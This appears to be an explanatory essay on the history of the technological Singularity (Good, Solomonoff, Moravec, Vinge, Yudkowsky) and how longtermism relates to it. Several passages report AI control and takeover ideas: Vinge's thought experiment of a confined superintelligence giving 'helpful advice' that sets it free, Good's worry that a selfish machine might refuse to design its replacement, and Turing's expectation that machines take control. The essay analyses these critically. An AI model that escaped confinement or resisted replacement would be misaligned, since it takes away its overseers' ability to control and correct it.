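# The Singularity of the 1990s and 2000s and what longtermism took from it

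## What the Singularity and longtermism each claim

From the 1990s onwards, a small circle of writers and programmers expected smarter-than-human intelligence to cause a break in history, which they called the Singularity. Many of them thought it would come within decades. Longtermism, a younger idea from moral philosophy, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Singularity is a forecast about technology, while longtermism is a claim about what people ought to care about, so a person can accept either without the other. For example, someone might care a great deal about the welfare of people in the year 10,000 and doubt that superhuman machines will ever exist. Newcomers can easily confuse the two ideas because many longtermists now work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

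### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Several of the early writers thought that people with enhanced brains, as well as computers, might become superintelligent.

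Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, while a soft one lasts years or decades. In a soft takeoff, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes, and rival projects would have time to catch up. In a hard takeoff, the builders of the first superintelligence might have only one chance to get it right.

Longtermists rely heavily on expected value, a concept from decision theory. An action's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives therefore has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, show how this affects estimates of the future population. If ten billion people live in each century for the next million years, there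 will be 10<sup>14</sup> lives. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion beings per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about 100. Very large outcomes dominate the average even when they are improbable. Critics often object that this can make an action rank highest because of a payoff that will almost certainly never happen.

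### Three schools of Singularity thought

By 2007 people used "the Singularity" to mean quite different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these meanings into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

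The core claim of the accelerating change school is that people's intuitions about change are linear, so they expect roughly as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But people use technology to develop more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, an observer who sees it grow to 2 and expects one more unit every two years will predict 11 after two decades, when the true figure is 1,024. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can say with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and adds the writer Alvin Toffler with a question mark. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky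 founded, lists some of the curves the school appeals to, including those for computer chips, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil extrapolates from such curves to put the Singularity in 2045.

Followers of the event horizon school start from the observation that humans have been the most intelligent creatures on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that human brains have produced all social and technological progress. Their core claim is that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence itself, through AI or devices that connect brains to computers, and that the resulting future will be different in kind from the present and stranger than most science fiction. Their strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. They reason that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind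 to know what it would do, just as a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

Yudkowsky credits this school to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay spread the idea, and says that the event horizon was the original meaning of "Singularity". By his account, as reported in the magazine Reason (2007), the idea began when Vinge found it hard to write about a future with greater-than-human minds, since people would be to those minds as ants are to people. Vinge compared that future to a black hole, whose event horizon is a boundary that outside observers cannot see past.

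The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that intelligence and technology can improve each other in a feedback loop. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can produce minds more intelligent than any existing human, those minds can produce better technology for making minds. For example, people with a computer attached to their brains would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of the device. Yudkowsky lists the statistician I. J. Good and himself as advocates.

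The strong version adds a condition and a speed. The condition is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compares this to a chain of nuclear fissions that has gone critical, and the arithmetic explains why the threshold lies at one. If each improvement leads to *k* others, the total that follows from a single improvement is

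1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

When *k* is below one, this sum approaches 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9, the process dies out after a total of ten improvements. When *k* is above one, the sum grows without limit. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and only something outside the loop, such as the limits of physics, can stop the growth. The work would also proceed at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. Yudkowsky expects the process to reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential path. The weak point in the argument is that the core claim doesn't determine the value of *k*, and improvements could become harder to find as fast as minds become better at finding them.

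Yudkowsky says that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He does not explain how the core claims support one another, but the links are fairly clear. If technology is accelerating, the tools for improving intelligence may arrive sooner than people expect. Those tools would make the future different in kind, and a feedback loop would make the difference larger. The support is loose, because an intelligence explosion could just as well follow a century of slow progress, and a strange future could come from superhuman minds that never improve themselves.

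Yudkowsky uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the present curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind more capable than his own. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should outpace the old curve once such minds do the engineering. Yudkowsky stops there, but the strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other. Anyone who predicts rapid progress towards the limits of physics is describing something about the world after superintelligence, which nobody can do if the strong event horizon claim is true.

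Yudkowsky separated the schools because writers kept mixing them into what he calls "Singularity paste". Newspaper readers came away with a fourth meaning, that some crazy nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen, which he did not consider a thesis at all. He also criticized a definition from the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that formed around 1990, for whom the Singularity was the moment of fastest technological development. In his view, a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and this definition has neither. His classification is partisan, since he belonged to one of the schools he was describing. It is still the most useful way to divide the subject, because later thinkers could adopt one of the claims and drop the rest. LessWrong, for example, broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion, according to its wiki.

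### Longtermism and its three parts

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and then do it), gave longtermism its usual definition in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The Centre for Effective Altruism's explainer *Longtermism* quotes his two versions. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill word the strong version slightly differently, as the view that no feature of what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future. They make a formal case for it in terms of expected value.

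In an August 2022 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said he defended the weaker version in public because he was much more confident of it and because he thought the choice made no practical difference for the time being. Society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future, he said, and he would be very happy with 1%.

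Longtermists use "long-term" in an unusual sense. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (eds., 2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that familiar appeals for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty cover decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists have in mind the effects of present actions thousands or even millions of years from now.

The argument has three parts. MacAskill states each in a short sentence, and the philosopher Baggini quotes all three in *Save the Children's Children*, a review of the book. The first is "Future people count." In the interview, MacAskill illustrates this with a hiker who drops glass on a trail. If the hiker knows that someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years, the delay is no reason to leave it there. Likewise, a genocide that kills 100,000 people would be just as bad in 10,000 years as in 1,000.

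The next claim is that there could be a great many future people. Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years. MacAskill estimates that if they last only as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive today. They would last hundreds of millions of years more if they survived until the Earth became uninhabitable, and far longer if they settled other star systems. He does not claim to know which of these will happen, and he gives some probability to extinction within our lifetimes. But even a modest probability of the longer futures makes the expected number of future people enormous.

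Longtermism's remaining claim is that people alive now can affect how the future goes. MacAskill sees two ways to do this. One is to make civilisation last longer by reducing the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The other is to make the future better for however long it lasts, above all by improving the values that guide it. The options are limited because most effects fade. MacAskill looked for technical standards that had become permanent, as people often say the QWERTY keyboard has, and found "approximately zero examples".

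The case for preventing extinction faces another objection. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived never exist, so it is unclear whether anyone has lost anything. MacAskill replies that creating a life of nothing but torment would plainly be wrong, and he sees no reason why creating a wonderful life should not likewise count as good. He also calls this one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy. In *Summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley notes that a reader who rejects this reply can still accept longtermism, since they could still try to make future lives less bad.

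None of the three parts mentions machines. A philosopher could have written all of them in 1950, before anyone had proposed an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill's own appeals to common sense include the disposal of nuclear waste. Machines come in when longtermists estimate the number of future lives and identify ways to affect the far future. They affect the estimates because conscious computer programs might count as people. One set of estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use gives 10<sup>14</sup> future lives for a civilisation that stays on Earth and 10<sup>18</sup> if digital life is possible. Thornley names guiding the development of artificial superintelligence as a way to affect the far future, alongside preventing pandemics and detecting asteroids.

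MacAskill comes closest to the older ideas when he explains why AI matters so much. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems take over research and development, thousands of years' worth of technological progress might happen within our lifetimes, and that systems of about human intelligence might not take long to become far more intelligent than people. In the vocabulary of 2007, this is an intelligence explosion with a short takeoff. In that passage, however, he cites economic modelling, not Good or Vinge. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then warned listeners not to conclude that longtermism is synonymous with worrying about AI and pandemics.

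### How to show descent

Similar ideas can arise independently, so a claim that longtermism descends from the Singularity needs evidence that ideas passed from one to the other. The available evidence concerns people, money, arguments and vocabulary.

Someone who worked for a Singularity organisation and later founded a longtermist one, or taught people who did, may have carried ideas from one to the other, but may also have changed their mind in between. Funding is better documented than this kind of influence. If a donor paid for both kinds of work, at least one person saw them as related, but the grants do not prove that the recipients took any ideas from each other.

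Arguments are stronger evidence, particularly when the later author names the earlier one. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a precedent. They credit him with arguing that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity ultimately settles space. A reader can accept this conclusion without expecting superintelligence, so although Bostrom took part in the Singularity discussions of the 1990s, his argument need not have come from their central idea.

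Vocabulary is the easiest kind of evidence to find and probably the easiest to misread. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, keeps Good's phrase but attaches a more detailed theory to it, dividing his single loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The paper examines which of these loops would have to run for progress to accelerate, and argues that the software loop is likely to come first because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. In MacAskill's interview, by contrast, the idea appears without the old words, so a search for "Singularity" in longtermist writing would miss some of what longtermism shares with the earlier idea.

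## Runaway growth and the first thinking machines, 1958 to 1992

The word "singularity" came into discussions of the future from mathematics. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and one of the first theorists of computing, died in 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

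Ulam gives the subject one sentence. He does not date the conversation or make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity", and he does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Ulam also reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that he then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately afterward, and none came.

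### How a quantity can reach infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. Fast growth alone does not produce one. Suppose a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own size:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*

This is exponential growth. *x* doubles every 0.69 units of time. If it starts at 1, it reaches about 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup> after 100 units, and it remains finite at every later time.

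Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises as *x* gets larger:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>1+*e*</sup>, with *e* above 0

If *x* starts at 1, the solution is

*x* = 1/(1 − *et*)<sup>1/*e*</sup>

The bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/*e*, where *x* becomes infinite. With *e* = 1, *x* reaches 2 at time 1/2, 4 at time 3/4 and 8 at time 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before time 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. A smaller *e* only delays the infinity. With *e* = 0.1, it comes at time 10.

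No real population or economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail by that date. A forecaster who trusts the curve up to now can conclude that something will change before then, but can't use the equation to work out what.

### The population curve that ended in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois found a hyperbolic curve in real data. *Science* published their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", in November 1960.

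Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply for a while and then level off. The three authors argued that people are different because they communicate. As people form larger coalitions, they come to act like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population may face fewer dangers and live better. The authors therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, *N*. This is the hyperbolic equation with *e* close to 1, and it gives

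*N* = *K*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date of the infinity and *K* and *k* are constants. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best values were *t*<sub>0</sub> = 2026.87, *K* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> and *k* = 0.99, and the curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

The 0.87 of a year puts the infinity in mid-November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so nobody could take the exact day seriously, and the later *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the title a "public-relations masterpiece". The original authors were partly joking. They remarked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and they ran the curve backwards to find that a lone Adam lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe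 existed.

For 1960, the formula divides 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> by 66.87<sup>0.99</sup>, or about 64.1, which gives 2.8 billion people. Repeating the calculation for later years lets us compare the forecast with rounded estimates of the real population.

| Year | Years left until *t*<sub>0</sub> | Curve (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
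| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the doomsday curve predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the paper and its deadline. Then the population fell behind the curve. To stay on it, the population would have had to grow by 3.7% a year in 2000 and 14% a year in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

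Population growth slowed because birth rates fell, and they fell early in rich countries, where food was plentiful. The three authors had assumed that better living conditions would keep producing faster population growth, but richer parents mostly chose to have fewer children. The model also leaves out finite resources, which the physics site rf.mokslasplius.lt offers as an explanation in *End of the world in 2026?*, but shortages did not cause the slowdown. Biology would eventually have made the predicted growth impossible anyway. A population on the model's curve doubles in about half the time remaining, so with one year left it would have to double in six months, less than the length of a pregnancy.

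In the feedback loop, more people produced better technology, which in turn supported more people. Then better technology stopped leading to population growth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), concluded that runaway growth could resume if money could buy researchers directly, in the form of machines. I. J. Good had already proposed a loop of this kind in 1959, a year before the population paper appeared.

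### Good's argument

The computing pioneer Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow.

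He described the route in more detail in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Babies took billions of years to evolve, but their human form developed only in the last million or so, so he thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, reaching a baby's intelligence would be mostly a matter of expense, and reaching an infant Newton's would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

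The famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
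4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The argument also depends on someone being able to build such a machine. Good thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed it would happen in 1978.

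By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, including designing machines, so it could produce better designs than people do. But those designs would not necessarily be better than the machine itself. Good's argument requires the machine to design something better than itself, and its successors to keep doing the same by large enough steps. The definition guarantees neither. It also compares the machine with individuals, although large communities of engineers design computers, and one machine cleverer than each of them might still get less done than all of them together.

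Good had considered some of these doubts in 1962. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. If there were one, the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The proviso about docility is hard to satisfy, because if people must learn from the machine how to control it, it has to be cooperative before they have any reliable means of control. In his 1959 essay, Good more directly required that the builders give machines the aim of serving human beings. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1962 he wrote that machines would have to be properly "motivated", and pointed out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had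 a motive. In these passages he did not explain how to give a machine an aim as broad as serving people, or how to check that it has that aim.

Good nevertheless wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on" its early construction. James Barrat, a writer on the dangers of AI, writes in Gizmodo that Good thought only better thinking could save humanity from problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. In his 1962 essay, Good hoped that medicine would make giant strides every month and that the machines would offer political and economic advice, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they themselves had caused. He thought there should eventually be only one machine, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between machines. If America and Russia each built one, he wrote, the two would "presumably" meet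 by satellite link and decide to join together, but he gave no reason why machines built by enemies would agree so easily.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Good offered no equation, so his intelligence explosion had no timetable beyond his guesses. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, supplied an equation two decades later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out milestones that distinguish one human-level machine from a research community of them, a distinction missing from Good's argument. Machines that could improve themselves and read English would follow a general theory of problem solving. Then a machine would reach roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science, a later one would match the capacity of the entire computer science community, and a final one would be many times more capable than that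 community.

His model covers the last step. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

By the first equation, the community grows faster when money buys more computing. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff took it that with only the human community at work, a dollar would buy twice as much computing every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Combining the equations gives

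d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The *c*² term makes this hyperbolic, and for large *c* it has almost the same form as the population curve, with artificial researchers in place of children. It reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff calculated a wait of 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Cutting the spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

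To add costs to the model, he guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million, and someone who spent $10 million a year from then on would reach the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He was much less sure when the earlier milestones would arrive. He thought the general theory of problem solving, which he considered the most critical bottleneck, might take one to fifty years.

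Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that the weakest part of his own was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past progress had depended on radically new devices, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith that more would follow. But he thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the result to having relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and the rest of a century's science arrive in a single year.

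He said less about another weak point, the model's assumption that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed at which computing improves, however many of the easy discoveries have already been made. If each advance is harder than the last, the infinity can disappear. Whether advances do get harder later became a central question in economists' models of AI-driven growth.

Solomonoff also wrote as if people would stay in charge. He wanted machines to explain new technologies and predict the results of social policies, and he doubted whether people would use that help wisely. His essay has no equivalent of Good's condition that the machine be docile.

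### Moravec's brain estimate and Vinge's column

Solomonoff's dates depended on how much computing a brain does, which he had only guessed. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out an estimate in *Mind Children* (1988). He began with the retina, which does a similar job to the vision programs he wrote for robots, and reckoned that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to match it. He put the whole brain at about 10,000 times that, or ten trillion calculations per second. If computers kept improving at the same pace, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

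The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does, and it covers only hardware. Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations per second in the early 2000s, but nobody had a program that could make one as intelligent as a person. Moravec later postponed his predicted date for human-level AI to 2040. Solomonoff's emphasis on the missing theory looks better in hindsight than either man's calculations about machines.

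None of these writers called their forecast "the Singularity". Vinge had begun using the term in January 1983, in a one-page opinion column for the magazine *Omni*. He describes the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website. In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, a blogger writing as Socrates (2012) reproduces the page and credits it with the first use of the term in its present technological sense.

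In the column, Vinge argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he already used his comparison with a black hole. Here he meant its centre, where the equations of general relativity produce infinities and physicists can no longer use them to predict what happens. Human understanding could fail in a similar way without any quantity growing hyperbolically. Good had come close to Vinge's view when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", but he still expected it to produce medical advances and economic advice.

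Vinge turned the idea into fiction in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a novel about a few people living after the rest of humanity has disappeared. They don't know whether the others died or became something greater. In an afterword, Vinge wrote that the real Singularity was very unlikely to be such a clean disappearance.

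## Vinge's essay of 1993

In March 1993, Vinge was one of four keynote speakers at a symposium held by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio. According to NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to stimulate thinking about the technologies needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge's paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expanded the one-page *Omni* column into a full argument. Vinge thought people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version of the paper that winter.

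### Four routes and a date

Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought science might produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman being.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
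- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the existence of several routes as a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. But the routes are not independent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added that the biological route also does, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four could fail together.

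Vinge cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend. Moravec also spoke at the symposium, and in his paper there, *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which means it doubled about every two years. Based largely on this trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. In 2003 Vinge still thought the range reasonable.

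Vinge did not explain how he derived those two dates from the trend. He described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, which meant between 2002 and 2032. A more optimistic minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate, engineers would close the smaller gap in 20 years and the larger one in about 67.

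Moravec's estimate of the brain's power rose from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His forecast for affordable hardware stayed at around 2030 because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected. Even if prices had fallen only as fast as he expected, a tenfold error would have delayed the date by less than seven years. Software was a much bigger uncertainty. Vinge expected many false starts in developing it, and thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. Adding a delay of unknown length to a range of 2002 to 2032 could easily give a date after 2030.

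### The runaway

Vinge expected the same feedback loop as Good, but he supported it with an analogy from evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads, while natural selection tests solutions in the real world over generations. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. He thought developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

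The analogy gives some reason to expect a speed-up, but no estimate of its size. A simulation is only useful if it matches reality, and engineers who want to know whether a new chip works eventually have to make one. Participants in Moravec's workshop at the symposium raised another doubt, according to notes in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). They remarked that two heads are better than one but a lot of heads make a bureaucracy, and wondered whether a collective of machine minds might be slowed in the same way. Vinge did not address either kind of delay.

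Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also thought Good had failed to pursue the most disturbing consequences of his argument. Vinge thought people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs.

### The opaque wall

Vinge suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do for us, were perhaps the first to feel the effects. They had once been able to place godlike beings millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations showed something unknowable arriving soon, so they "felt an opaque wall across the future". In the *Omni* column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*, he had already complained that a story set more than a century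 ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He later told Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet had a singularity.

Vinge gave the reason most plainly in a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes. He said that once human-equivalent machines arrived, people would no longer be the source of the creative impetus, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The novelists' trouble is fairly weak evidence for this, because a novelist needs characters whose motives readers can follow, while a forecaster may be able to say something useful about a civilisation without understanding anyone in it.

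Vinge was more willing to predict the years before the Singularity than what would follow it. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would also catch on faster. They had taken decades to spread when he began writing, and by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old. He expected the Singularity itself to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". He could describe what would happen a month or a day later only by analogy to the rise of humankind.

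### Could anything prevent it?

Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. He cited arguments by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle that machines could not have minds. If they were right, or if neurons were as powerful as some people at the workshop suspected, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful computers that never woke up. He wrote that this would probably seem like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

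By 2003 he thought he had left out the strongest objection, which was that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-serious law, in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, *S*, depends on the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

*S* = *a* log *H*

Here *a* is a constant. Each time *H* grows a thousandfold, *S* increases by the same amount. At Moravec's rate this would happen every twenty years, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge listed some symptoms to look out for, including enormous software projects that fail and programs that grow more bloated with less and less payoff.

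In 1993, Vinge insisted that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He later qualified this in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, saying that a catastrophe might prevent it and calling the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario.

### Three arguments against control

Vinge argued that a ban would fail. He thought work would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade the work would only ensure that someone else made the advances first.

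Vinge's argument about competition fits badly with what he wrote about Good, that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. If that is true, the country that builds one may gain nothing from winning the race, and a government that understood this would have little reason to compete. The argument is stronger when applied to the smaller advances along the way. Each of these benefits its owner, so competitors could end up building a superhuman machine without ever deciding that they wanted one. Vinge did not discuss whether governments could agree to stop and verify each other's compliance.

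Vinge next considered a proposal from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming but proposed to confine them, physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, given years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters. The masters can't easily protect themselves by ignoring the advice, since they presumably built the machine to get it.

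But more time to think does not automatically give a prisoner more information. In a year of its own thinking, Vinge's prisoner would observe about 32 seconds of its masters' behaviour, and it could test a trick on them only as fast as they replied. The masters could also switch it off between questions. The thought experiment makes confinement look risky, but it does not establish Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

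His last argument concerned rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for the robots in his stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He still found Asimov's dream of a willing slave wonderful. It would have 1,000 times a person's abilities and could grant their every safe wish with 99.9% of its time left over.

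Here Vinge treated safety as a restriction that makes a machine less capable. A machine that did not want to do harm would need no such restriction, and he gave no reason why it would be less capable. His arguments against rules and bans both depend on competition. If rivals could make and enforce an agreement, only his argument about confinement would remain.

Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad" if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity. Humanity might become extinct, but he thought there might be scarier possibilities. Superhuman beings might use minds of about human ability as components. Some of these minds might only process signals, while others might have a single-minded dedication that people in 1993 would have treated as a mental illness. Vinge recalled a rule he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted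 that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior being would gain.

### The fast dog

The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, confined to a house, has an ordinary human mind that runs very fast. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, and thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But if it ran a million times faster than the minds outside, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

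Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living." He implied that it would not, since extra time wouldn't help a dog grasp something like algebra. He allowed that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. By analogy, a strongly superhuman mind could have thoughts that no person would ever understand, however long they tried.

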